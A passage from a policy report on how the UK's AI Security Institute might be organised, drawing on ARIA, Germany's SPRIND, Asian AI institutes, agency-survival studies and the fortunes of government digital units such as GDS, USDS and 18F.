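Many of ARIA's other freedoms are set out in an agreement with its sponsoring department. The UK government's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) promises "maximum autonomy" over research, procedures and culture. ARIA chooses its programmes without ministers' involvement, and people with relevant technical expertise decide which projects get money.

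The agreement also loosens two Treasury controls that slow down other public bodies. ARIA can appoint up to 24 people outside the Treasury's approval thresholds for senior pay, according to Wonkhe, a higher education policy site. Investing in novel or contentious research should not count as "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending, which normally needs the Treasury's consent. Without this second exemption, ARIA might have needed consent for most of what it was set up to do.

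An exemption for 24 roles would let AISI make serious offers to the few people it most wanted. Paying 24 researchers £260,000 each, the bottom of the range Anthropic advertised for a London engineer in March 2026, would cost about £6.2 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes. That is less than a tenth of AISI's funding. AISI still could not match Anthropic's higher salaries this way.

ARIA also has more freedom over purchasing. When the government announced the agency, the technology trade association techUK reported that ARIA's programme managers would be exempt from public procurement regulations.

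The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ministers few ways to interfere with ARIA. The *ARIA independence agreement*, from BEIS, the business department that first sponsored the agency, limits the minister's role to essentials such as national security, necessary appointments and funding. The minister also sets the pay of ARIA's non-executive members under the act. Funding is the most powerful of these, because only the minister can make grants to ARIA under the act. A minister who disliked ARIA's research could reduce its next grant, but could not order the research to stop.

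### What ministers can still change

The pay exemption is in the framework agreement, so the government could presumably withdraw it without asking Parliament. It has already changed the agreement once. In April 2023, three months after ARIA was legally established, the government added a clause about climate change targets and environmental goals, according to the UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023). The clause only requires ARIA to "have regard" to these goals and preserves its other freedoms, but a less friendly government could use the same procedure to make a bigger change.

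ARIA's existence is better protected than its pay. Ministers cannot dissolve it by regulations until February 2032, ten years after the act passed. After that they can do so without a new act, once they have consulted ARIA and others. Parliament could still abolish ARIA at any time by passing another act. A government with a large majority could probably get one through, but it would have to find time for the bill and defend it in public.

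ARIA has also changed sponsoring departments more easily than a team inside a department would have. It began under the business department, moved to DSIT in 2023, and has been under the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) since the July 2026 reorganisation. Throughout, ARIA remained its staff's employer and the party to its contracts, whereas AISI's staff changed employer in the 2026 reorganisation.

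### SPRIND and the 2023 law

The German government founded SPRIND in Leipzig in December 2019 as a limited company. A company is quick to set up, and its employees are not career officials. But SPRIND spent public money, so federal budget rules still applied to it. To finance a project, it often had to create a subsidiary and lend money to that subsidiary, and it needed ministries' consent for many decisions. Its founding director, the software entrepreneur Rafael Laguna de la Vera, complained publicly about these restrictions.

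In late 2023 the German parliament passed the SPRIND Freedom Act to loosen restrictions on SPRIND. Under the law, SPRIND can award grants itself, buy shares in companies more easily, and keep some unspent money for later years. The law also relaxes the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a rule that stops publicly funded organisations from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees.

SPRIND was therefore a separate legal body for four years before it had much of the freedom people expect from one. A British government that turned AISI into a company or statutory body could make the same mistake if it left the usual pay and spending controls in place. AISI would then have a board but would still make researchers the same offers.

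The act that set up Britain's ARIA makes the agency hard to abolish, but its pay exemption is set out in an agreement rather than in the act. Germany put SPRIND's financial freedoms into law, but the federal government owns the company and could wind it up.

### AI institutes with an outside host

A government can get some of these benefits without creating a new body if it places a unit in an organisation that already has its own staff and pay system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations similar to AISI. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each placed theirs in a host organisation outside a core ministry.

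**Japan** launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency overseen by the economy ministry. The agency employs its own staff, who are not national civil servants, and sets their pay under government guidelines. Ministries and companies can also lend people to it.

**South Korea** opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory that employs the institute's researchers. In January 2024 the government had removed the laboratory and similar institutes from its list of public institutions, which loosened central limits on their headcount and wage bills. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute, so South Korea has given the work a legal basis without creating a separate employer.

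**Singapore** gave the job in 2024 to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The university hires the researchers on academic terms, so they can publish, supervise students and apply for other grants. It can also recruit foreign academics through its usual channels.

All three countries could start quickly because the host already had a payroll, laboratories and lawyers. The unit then has whatever freedom its host has. A university may set salaries more flexibly than the civil service and still pay far less than an AI company. The unit also has to compete with the host's other work for space, money and management attention. A university researcher may find it harder to get access to classified material than an official in the Cabinet Office would. It is too early to know whether the hosts will keep these institutes going when government interest fades.

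### Do separate bodies last longer?

Political scientists have studied the survival of government agencies for half a century, and their headline results look contradictory.

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 (85%) of 175 organisations that existed in American federal departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. Kaufman also estimated that government organisations died at about half the rate at which businesses failed. The book is the usual source for the belief that government bodies never die.

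*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reached a very different figure, finding that 62% of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had gone by the end of that period. Political turnover was a major cause, as agencies were at greater risk when opponents of the politicians who had created them came to power.

Much of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's figures comes from how they chose their agencies. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed at two dates, so he missed short-lived New Deal and wartime bodies, such as any founded in 1933 and closed in 1946. Many organisations on his 1923 list had already survived their riskiest early years. He also looked mainly at cabinet departments, while Lewis included independent agencies and followed each one from its creation. Lewis's figure is the better guide for a unit only three years old.

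In *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), Oliver James, Nicolai Petrovsky and colleagues used survival models to estimate how different factors changed UK executive agencies' risk of closure between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially if the agency got a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets was not associated with a higher risk of closure, and doing its job well apparently did not protect an agency from a new minister who wanted to make visible changes.

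That is discouraging for AISI, which a Conservative government created and which is often in the news. But executive agencies are legally part of their departments, so the study does not test whether a separate legal identity would have protected them. Closing an agency also does not always end its work, since a minister may merge the agency into its department and keep most of the staff.

The most direct evidence on legal protection comes from a later American study, Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), which found that agencies insulated from presidential control lasted longer than others. Insulated agencies have features such as a location outside the cabinet departments, a board instead of a single head, or fixed terms for board members. Some of the difference may come from the politics behind the design, because legislators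 are more likely to protect an agency that already has strong support.

Setting up a separate legal body probably protects a unit less in Britain than in the United States. An American president normally has to persuade Congress to abolish an agency that Congress created, while a British prime minister usually already has a majority in the House of Commons. In 2010 the coalition government reviewed about 900 public bodies and announced that it would abolish 192 of them. Founding acts slowed the abolition of statutory bodies but did not prevent it, because the government then passed the Public Bodies Act 2011, which let ministers abolish many of them by order.

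A law therefore probably lengthens a unit's life by making closure slower and more visible. But none of these studies measures whether an agency kept its pay freedoms or its best staff, so an agency could count as surviving in Lewis's data for decades after losing both.

### Legal powers for AISI

British political debate has mostly been about whether AISI should have legal powers over AI companies, which is a separate question from who employs its researchers. ARIA, for example, is a separate legal body but has no power to regulate anyone. A minister could also hold a legal power to inspect AI models and have AISI's civil servants exercise it.

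In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent should be "protected and strengthened". It also listed ten gaps in the UK's system for AI safety. The country has no legal right to see models before release, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a company from deploying a dangerous model.

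Giving any new powers to a separate regulator could help AISI with recruitment as well as access. Researchers who join to study unreleased models may not want to spend their time preparing enforcement cases, and companies may share more with a laboratory than with a body that can fine them. But the regulator would need people who could judge AISI's results, so two British public bodies would compete for the same scarce experts. Britain would also have to decide when AISI must give the regulator information that a company had shared in confidence.

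The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses, also wants a new regulator, though for different reasons. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) raises concerns about deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners and unfair decisions about workers. No single body coordinates the regulators who deal with such harms. The new regulator would need lawyers and investigators more than people who can test a frontier model for biological risks, so AISI would fit poorly within it.

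ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI the regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that AISI become an independent body under DSIT and issue three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations.
- Cloud providers and data centres would need one to run systems above 10^17 operations per second.
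- Companies building applications on a licensed model would need one too, with automatic approval if they did not significantly increase its capabilities.

A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. DSIT no longer exists, so the plan would need another sponsor. Under the plan, AISI would have to process applications, check data centres and defend its decisions in court, which might leave its researchers little time for research. ControlAI argues that the risk is too great to rely on companies' voluntary commitments.

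ControlAI also says that the government promised to put AISI on a statutory basis in its response to the 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers have since avoided repeating that promise. In July 2025, the junior minister Feryal Clark was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records that Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer in October to a question about binding regulatory functions.

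The government's position softened slightly in 2026. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Byrne said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

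At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, possibly from inside the companies' laboratories. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation and called AISI "a global asset". This is encouraging for AISI, but the principles are still some way from becoming a bill.

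### American bills for CAISI

Members of Congress tried to give CAISI a legal basis while it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have established the institute in law at NIST, and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have created a similar centre there under another name. Committees approved both bills in 2024, but the bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

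Under either bill, the institute's researchers would still have worked for NIST, subject to its pay bands and the federal pay ceiling. Either bill would have helped by giving the institute duties that a commerce secretary could not cancel with an announcement, though Congress could still have given it too little money to carry them out.

### Distance and delay

A separate AISI would probably find it harder to get a minister's attention. A statutory body could still send the Prime Minister a letter like the one of 29 November, but its staff would be less likely to attend the meetings where officials decide how to respond.

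A unit that becomes a separate legal body need not lose access to secret information. Britain's nuclear inspectors handle highly sensitive information, and since 2014 they have worked for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a statutory body outside the civil service. The government separated them from the Health and Safety Executive partly to give the regulator more freedom over recruitment and pay. AISI's researchers could keep their security clearances under a new employer. Intelligence agencies might still be more cautious about sharing information with an outside body, particularly one whose board members had business interests in AI.

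Delay is a more certain drawback. The government introduced the ARIA bill in March 2021, but the agency did not legally exist until January 2023, almost two years later. Ian Hogarth's taskforce became a permanent institute within five months of his appointment as chair. A bill to separate AISI would also take up its managers' time and leave staff unsure about their pensions and contracts while Parliament debated it.

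Once the act was in force, changing AISI's work could be slow too. The government needed no new law to put more emphasis on security when it renamed the institute, but it might have needed one if an act had defined AISI's functions narrowly. Some people would see this slowness as an advantage, since it would also stop ministers from dropping a line of research because a company or a foreign government disliked it. Parliament could define the functions broadly to leave room for change, but that would give AISI less protection.

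### Scrutiny and the dispute over ARIA's chair

The Freedom of Information Act does not cover ARIA. When the House of Lords debated this in November 2021, Viscount Stansgate argued that secrecy could damage the agency's work and reputation (Parallel Parliament, 2021). He thought that without freedom of information, Parliament would have little more than occasional appearances by the chair or chief executive before a committee. Baroness Noakes replied that the law is burdensome and very expensive to operate.

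Noakes had a reasonable point about a small agency, but the public would lose a way to find out about appointments. Much of what is known about DSIT's appointments by exception in summer 2024, including those at AISI, came from freedom of information requests. ARIA could ignore a similar request about its own staff. People can still ask its sponsoring department, but the department may not hold the details.

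In 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, tested the other safeguards when he took a job dealing with governments for Anthropic. ARIA funds AI research and licenses Anthropic's technology, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford had chaired the agency since 2022 and, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*, had also written the government's AI action plan as an adviser to the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer.

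Officials learned of the plan on 31 July. They assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August with the department's interim permanent secretary, including that Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Anthropic held that the job would not conflict with the ARIA post (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*).

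Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, disagreed. In her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made. Clifford decided to resign two days later. He explained that the new job should not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

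Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September and set out stricter terms for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might benefit the company disproportionately. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

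McDonald expressed confidence in these arrangements but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. The reply summarised the August safeguards but did not answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by staying out of decisions.

ARIA's legal separation made little difference to who handled the conflict of interest. A minister appoints the chair, so the department assessed the conflict, much as DSIT had assessed Hogarth's investments in 2023. Parliament got an answer faster this time. McDonald set out the terms of Clifford's last two months within two weeks of Onwurah's letter, whereas the details of Hogarth's agreement did not appear until 2025. But Onwurah could not have written before Clifford's job became public, a month after officials knew about it. A rule requiring public bodies to disclose such conflicts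 as soon as they assess them would have helped in both cases.

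## What happened to earlier government digital units

From 2011, several governments set up digital units, which are teams of designers, software engineers and product managers who improve online services and help departments buy technology. Like AISI, these units recruited from technology companies, compared themselves to start-ups and depended on a powerful politician. The oldest is now 15 years old, so it is possible to see what happened after the politicians left.

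Clarke (2019), in *Digital government units*, compared six of the earliest units, two in the United States and one each in Britain, Australia, Canada and the Canadian province of Ontario. Clarke used public documents from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed five officials, all from the British unit. The six units used similar methods. They released early versions of a service, tested them on users and kept improving them, and they split large contracts into smaller ones. But the British and Australian units could set rules for other departments, while the Canadian and American ones could mostly only offer help.

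For *Digital service teams in government*, Mergel interviewed 75 people from eight teams in seven countries between 2016 and 2018. Political leaders had given most of these teams their own budgets, freedom to hire and "air cover" when others criticised them. In Italy, the hiring freedom belonged to one person, Diego Piacentini, whom Prime Minister Matteo Renzi brought in from Amazon as a special commissioner. Piacentini could recruit a team of about 20 without the normal process.

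Neither study measured whether the units did better work than an ordinary IT department would have. Mergel's interviewees were mostly founders and staff, who had reason to speak well of their teams. Mergel counts Estonia's central IT office as a digital unit, while Clarke cites Estonia as evidence that a country can succeed without one. Clarke suspects that the methods may deserve more credit than the units.

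### How Britain's digital unit got its power

By 2009 the UK government was spending about £16 billion a year on IT, and a few large suppliers held many of the contracts. In October 2010 Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur advising ministers, recommended that one team in the Cabinet Office take charge of everything the government did online. The Government Digital Service (GDS) started in March 2011. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, sponsored it. Its first head, Mike Bracken, had run digital development at the *Guardian* newspaper.

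GDS does not seem to have needed new hiring rules. According to Mergel, it recruited under arrangements already in place for two older government websites, Directgov and Business Link. It did have unusual power over other departments' spending.

According to the National Audit Office's 2017 report on GDS, a department that wanted to spend more than £100,000 on an online service had to ask GDS for approval at key stages and show that its plans met GDS's standards. If the service would handle more than 100,000 transactions a year, GDS also assessed it three times before accepting it on GOV.UK, the single government website. Departments passed only 66% of these assessments between April 2014 and December 2016. GDS also restricted technology contracts worth more than £100 million.

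GDS reported that its spending controls saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016, about four times its total budget for those years. The true figure may be lower. Internal auditors gave only moderate assurance for the 2015-16 savings, because they were based on projections, and in 2013 the National Audit Office judged that just 41% of the savings from the controls were likely to last. GDS also irritated many departments by reviewing requests for less than £1 million, which took up 47% of the time it spent on the controls but produced 1% of the savings.

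Its staff and budget grew quickly:

| Financial year | Budget | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011-12 | £19.8 million | 173 |
| 2012-13 | £36.9 million | 228 |
| 2013-14 | £61.4 million | 345 |
| 2014-15 | £90.8 million | 493 |
| 2015-16 | £96.2 million | 653 |
| 2016-17 | £150.3 million | 911 (forecast) |
| 2019-20 | £77.2 million (planned) | 780 (planned) |

### The 2015 departures

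In GDS's early days, officials feared that it would not survive without Maude. Clarke found that they worried that the government might lose the next election or that a reshuffle might move Maude to another job.

Matt Hancock replaced Maude after the May 2015 election, and Bracken announced in August that he was leaving. He thanked Maude and Lane Fox for "unwavering support" in his farewell message, reprinted in The Mandarin's *Mike Bracken* (2015). Computer Weekly's *Why GDS doesn't matter*, an opinion article, attributes his departure mainly to the loss of Maude's backing. It also describes a disagreement with John Manzoni, the civil service's chief executive, in which Bracken wanted a strong central team to lead digital reform and Manzoni wanted departments to lead it.

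Bracken's deputy, Tom Loosemore, soon left too, as did the heads of strategy, design and user research. Hancock told Parliament that only six permanent staff, or 2% of the workforce, had resigned since May (Foster, 2015, *Government Digital Service*). Annual turnover was 19%, compared with 30% across the Cabinet Office. Chi Onwurah, then a Labour spokesperson, called the departures a "haemorrhaging" of digital talent.

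The BBC later obtained figures that supported Onwurah. Ten senior civil servants left GDS in the year to April 2016, and it had 21 senior posts that March (Flood, 2017). Only one senior official had left before 2015. Hancock's figures were probably accurate, but his turnover rate covered the whole workforce and did not show that a large share of the leadership had left. The BBC could not find out how many of the ten had stayed in government.

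ComputerworldUK's *Will Whitehall platform plans survive the Government Digital Service shake-up* cited unnamed sources who expected GDS to lose 100 staff before December. Instead, the government gave GDS £455 million for the next four years, and by March 2016 it had 160 more staff than a year earlier. GDS had more money and staff than ever, but many of the people who built it had left. Interim workers made up 41% of its workforce in early 2016, compared with about 20% before March 2015.

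### How GDS lost its powers and got them back

Bracken's successor, Stephen Foreshew-Cain, left after ten months. In a blog post, the Civil Service (2016) praised his team for "a newly collaborative approach" to departments, which included changes to the spending controls. His replacement, Kevin Cunnington, went further. From April 2017 GDS planned to review each department's technology plans for the next 18 months and to have departments review one another's projects. This would reduce paperwork but give GDS less control over individual projects. Digital units elsewhere were also moving from strong-arm tactics to support, according to Ross's *Digital units* (2020).

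The National Audit Office found that many people in government thought GDS was struggling to adapt as departments developed their own programmes. GDS had also put a lot of money into Verify, a system for proving identity online, and expected 25 million people to use it by 2020. In February 2017, Verify had 1.1 million accounts. Only 12 services used it, and nine of those also let people log in another way.

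GDS then lost some of its responsibilities. Theresa May's government moved data policy to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), according to ITPro's *Prime minister strips government data function from GDS*. In 2021 the government created the Central Digital and Data Office, a separate Cabinet Office team that took over digital strategy, standards and the spending controls from GDS. GDS kept GOV.UK and other shared services. UKAuthority reported that by 2023 the National Audit Office was describing the new office as the leader of digital transformation in central government.

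After the 2024 election, Labour moved both teams to DSIT, along with the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public services (Markson, 2024, *Digital bodies move from Cabinet Office to DSIT*). In January 2025 DSIT merged all three with the Geospatial Commission and called the result the Government Digital Service, according to UKAuthority's *Interview with Feryal Clark, Minister for AI and Digital Government*. Five months later, the Prime Minister also gave GDS responsibility for the public sector's cyber security (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). By then, GDS had recovered most of what it lost in 2021, about four years earlier.

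According to the Institute for Government, the move to DSIT still caused problems because senior posts were hard to fill and so much was reorganised. DSIT had just got through these problems when the government abolished it in July 2026. On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported that it was uncertain which department would host GDS. The government confirmed the next day that GDS would join DCMS, its third host in just over two years.

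DCMS's most senior official, Susannah Storey, now also heads the government's digital and data profession (Markson, 2026, *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession*). But responsibility for getting public bodies to use AI went to the Cabinet Office, so GDS probably lost some of the work it had gained in 2025.

GDS started in the department that oversees the rest of the civil service. Its new department, which is also responsible for museums, sport and broadcasting, may find it harder to make larger departments follow GDS's standards. The same reorganisation moved AISI the other way, into the centre of government.

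### Three American units in 2025

In 2013 the Obama administration launched HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance, and it failed on its first day. A small team of engineers repaired it, and in August 2014 the White House set up the US Digital Service (USDS) to do similar work across government. Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer, was its first head.

A group of Presidential Innovation Fellows, most of them from the private sector, had already founded another unit, 18F, in March 2014. They set it up in the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Hillary Hartley, one of 18F's founders, called it "a consultancy inside the U.S. federal government" in a Lawfare interview. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, created the Defense Digital Service in 2015 to do the same kind of work for the military.

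None of the three could block another agency's spending as GDS could. USDS and 18F issued design standards for federal websites but told agencies that following them was optional. Both units grew anyway. The administration's budget proposals for 2017 would have put USDS teams in 25 agencies and raised its staff to 500. Mergel gives a rough total of 1,000 technologists for USDS and 18F together, which may include people who had already left.

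| Unit | Host | Main source of money | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Office of Management and Budget, in the White House | Money from Congress | President Trump made it the US DOGE Service in January |
| 18F | GSA | Fees from other agencies | GSA closed it in March |
| Defense Digital Service | Department of Defense | The defence budget | Most of its staff resigned |

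All three survived Trump's first term. Clarke reported doubts in 2017 about whether technologists who had joined under Obama would work for Trump, but enough did for the units to continue.

In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, Trump renamed USDS and put it at the centre of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting programme associated with Elon Musk. In February the administration dismissed about 40 of the original staff, and 21 others resigned together in protest. The Wikipedia article *United States Digital Service* distinguishes the renamed service from the temporary DOGE organisation, which was due to expire in July 2026. The renamed service had no end date, so it continued, but it lost much of its staff and its original purpose.

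GSA closed 18F on 1 March, a few weeks before the unit's 11th anniversary, and laid off its staff, according to Gizmodo. GSA then sent layoff notices to people across its other technology teams (Biometric Update's *Chaos and consequences in Trump's government-wide digital overhaul*). The Defense Digital Service lost most of its staff that spring, after pressure from DOGE.

### Whether money and legal status mattered

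Each unit's funding model affected its everyday work. USDS could concentrate on whatever the White House considered urgent. 18F had to find agencies willing to pay for its time, and operated at a loss after borrowing $30 million from a GSA fund.

In 2025 these differences gave neither unit much protection. Fees from other agencies did not save 18F, because GSA could close it. Money from Congress kept USDS going, but the president could still change what it did. Its position in the White House had been an advantage under Obama, but made it attractive to take over under Trump because it already had offices, a budget and working relationships with technology staff across government.

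Congress had not created any of the three by law, so closing or changing them didn't require its consent. In 2017 it passed the Talent Act, which covers the Presidential Innovation Fellows, but the act didn't protect 18F, which fellows had founded. Even a law establishing 18F might not have saved it, because the same administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development despite that agency's basis in law.

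Former staff have since looked for their own mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sacred Cows* describes discussions among more than 100 people, including some who still worked for federal, state and local digital teams. *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results*, also from the Federation, reports their complaints that USDS, 18F and other federal teams had no shared strategy and competed for limited resources. These problems may explain why the teams achieved less than they hoped, but it seems less likely that a better strategy would have saved them from a president who wanted to use USDS for something else.

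### Canada's quieter absorption

The Canadian Digital Service lost its place at the centre of government without a change of prime minister. Justin Trudeau's government announced the service in the March 2017 budget and gave it C$25 million for three years. Its sponsor was Scott Brison, then president of the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and management. The unit belonged to the board's secretariat and had about 20 staff in its first year.

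It had no power over other departments' hiring or spending. A founding member told Mergel that it was "more of a voluntary mechanism" than GDS and needed a different relationship with departments. It therefore looked for problems that several departments shared, so that other departments could reuse what it built. For the tax agency, it studied how people on low incomes file their returns.

The unit continued after Brison left the government in 2019. In 2023, with Trudeau still in office, the government moved it to Employment and Social Development Canada, a large department that runs pensions and other benefits. The department had many services that needed improving, but the unit now belonged to one of the departments it had been set up to help, so it probably had less freedom to choose its work.

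Ryan Androsoff, a founder of the Canadian unit, argues from a later shake-up of digital teams in Canada that digital units must fundamentally change how governments operate to have an impact (GovInsider, *Canada's digital government journey at a crossroads*).

### Why the units lost power

Losing a sponsor clearly hurts a digital unit, but it rarely ends the unit immediately. The head of GDS and much of its leadership left within a year of Maude's departure, yet its budget went up. In Italy, Renzi resigned a few months after Piacentini started work, but Piacentini's team was still hiring when Mergel interviewed him. The American units continued for eight years after Obama left office. They fell when a new administration had its own plans for them, which is a different problem from lacking a sponsor.

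Resistance from departments fits the British case best. Officials resented GDS's control over their spending, and some also resented its manner. A digital manager in another department told Clarke that GDS staff were "not troubled by the twin demons of modesty and humility". Rumours that the government would break up GDS recurred as departments challenged its authority. GDS later softened its controls and then lost them to another team. New Zealand's chief technology officer told Clarke that his country had deliberately avoided this kind of central power and had made more lasting progress as a result, though he had reason to favour his own country's approach.

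Resistance explains much less about what happened in the United States. Agency IT chiefs had complained of being left out, and lobbyists for technology companies told Congress in 2016 that innovation should be left to the private sector. In 2017 GSA's inspector general found that 18F had broken the agency's IT security rules. Aaron Snow, a co-founder of 18F, replied that the report was about compliance, not security. But members of Congress supported both units at the 2016 hearing, and the president and his appointees made the 2025 decisions. The Canadian government moved its unit even though the unit had no power to make departments do anything.

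GDS's success may also have weakened its position. By December 2014 it had finished moving departments' websites to GOV.UK. Its programme to redesign 25 major services ended in March 2015, two months before Maude left. Departments had hired their own digital leaders and adopted many of its methods, so they could reasonably ask why they still needed its permission.

But the job was far from finished when the redesign programme ended. Only 15 of the 25 services were fully online. GDS had cost and benefit data for 22 of the 25, and expected only 12 of those to be worth the money. In nearly two-thirds of cases, a better website had not led to any improvement in the old computer systems behind it. Ministers also rebuilt a strong central unit in 2025, which suggests they did not think the work was complete.

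All of this happened to GDS at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. The most likely explanation is that departments had objected to its powers for years, and these objections began to matter once Maude was no longer there to overrule them. The success of GOV.UK then made the objections sound more reasonable.

GDS probably survived because the rest of government uses its services every day. Ministers could move its spending controls to another team with little disruption, but someone has to keep GOV.UK running. 18F mostly built things for its clients, who could keep them after it closed. Login.gov, a shared system for signing in to federal websites, outlasted 18F for much the same reason that GOV.UK has outlasted several versions of GDS.

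### How far the comparison applies to AI institutes

Digital units change services that belong to other departments, whereas AI institutes mainly test models and give advice. Unlike GDS, AISI has never been able to stop a department from buying a computer system, so it should have fewer opponents in government. The companies whose models AISI tests have the most reason to resist it, and they can refuse it access.

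AISI is also easier to do without in the short term, because people could still pay their taxes and claim their pensions if it closed. Its free testing software gives other institutes a reason to want it to continue, but they are mostly abroad and have no say in its budget.

On the other hand, AISI will find it easier to show that its work isn't finished. A government can finish moving its websites to a single address, but every new AI model needs testing. Ministers who wanted to close AISI would have to argue that companies or private testers could do the job instead.

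The evidence also comes from very few cases. The three American units faced the same president in the same few months, so they are closer to one case than three. GDS inspired all the others to some extent, and they copied its methods and hired some of the same people. The units may therefore have shared weaknesses that an AI institute would not have.

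## Changes of government and the AI institutes

AISI has operated under three prime ministers and CAISI under two presidents. Both institutes still exist, but every new leader has changed the one they inherited in some way.

### What a new leader can change

A British prime minister can move a team between departments with a written statement to Parliament. Starmer's 2025 statement on public sector cyber security was "effective immediately". AISI is just as easy to move because it has no founding act. CAISI has none either, and a commerce secretary could rename it and rewrite its tasks with an announcement.

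Only some of these changes threaten a unit's hiring and pay exceptions:

| What changes | Effect on the exceptions |
|---|---|
| Host | Can end them. DSIT held AISI's class approval, and NIST holds CAISI's direct-hire authority |
| Name | None |
| Mission | Can weaken the case for them, since regulators grant many exceptions to meet a particular need |
| Leaders | None directly, but a new leader may not fight to renew them |
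| Budget | They stay in force, but the unit may be unable to afford new staff |
| Access to ministers | None directly, but the unit loses its best advocate if someone wants to withdraw them |

### From Safety to Security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created AISI and then lost the July 2024 election. New ministers tend to close bodies that their predecessors set up, so AISI was at some risk, but Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it. By then AISI had tested AI models and worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* puts the number of models tested at 16. The tests covered AI's effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities.

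On 14 February 2025 DSIT renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said AISI would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also got a criminal misuse team, whose jobs include finding ways to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse images, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The same article quotes The Register, a technology news site, which mocked the decision not to focus on bias.

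AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, played down the change. Sims quotes him as saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Hogarth had reason to present the change as continuity, and the quotation leaves out AISI's early work on society. But AISI had indeed always tested whether models could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a biological weapon.

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and wanted safety testing kept separate from industry partnerships. AISI has done the opposite, and its website advertises a deeper research partnership with Google DeepMind.

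After the name change, AISI continued to work on the risk that people might lose control of AI. Ten days after the change, Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. In an October 2025 answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government still listed autonomous systems among AISI's subjects, along with cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse. A year later, AISI's home page featured a study of how conversational AI persuades people, so some research on society continued too.

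The clearest loss is AISI's work on bias. People who wanted the institute to find out whether AI systems discriminate now have to rely on regulators with fewer technical staff. The change did not visibly harm recruitment, since AISI kept the same host and continued to make senior appointments under its class approval.

### A new host and a second taskforce

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. On 14 July DSIT (2026) had published its annual statement of how it accounts for public money. By 22 July its responsibilities had moved to other departments, and the government had announced that AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services would go to the Cabinet Office.

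Two days later the government said that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new organisation that combines the Prime Minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce would work there too. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce directs the government's AI strategy, with a remit to improve public services and increase growth.

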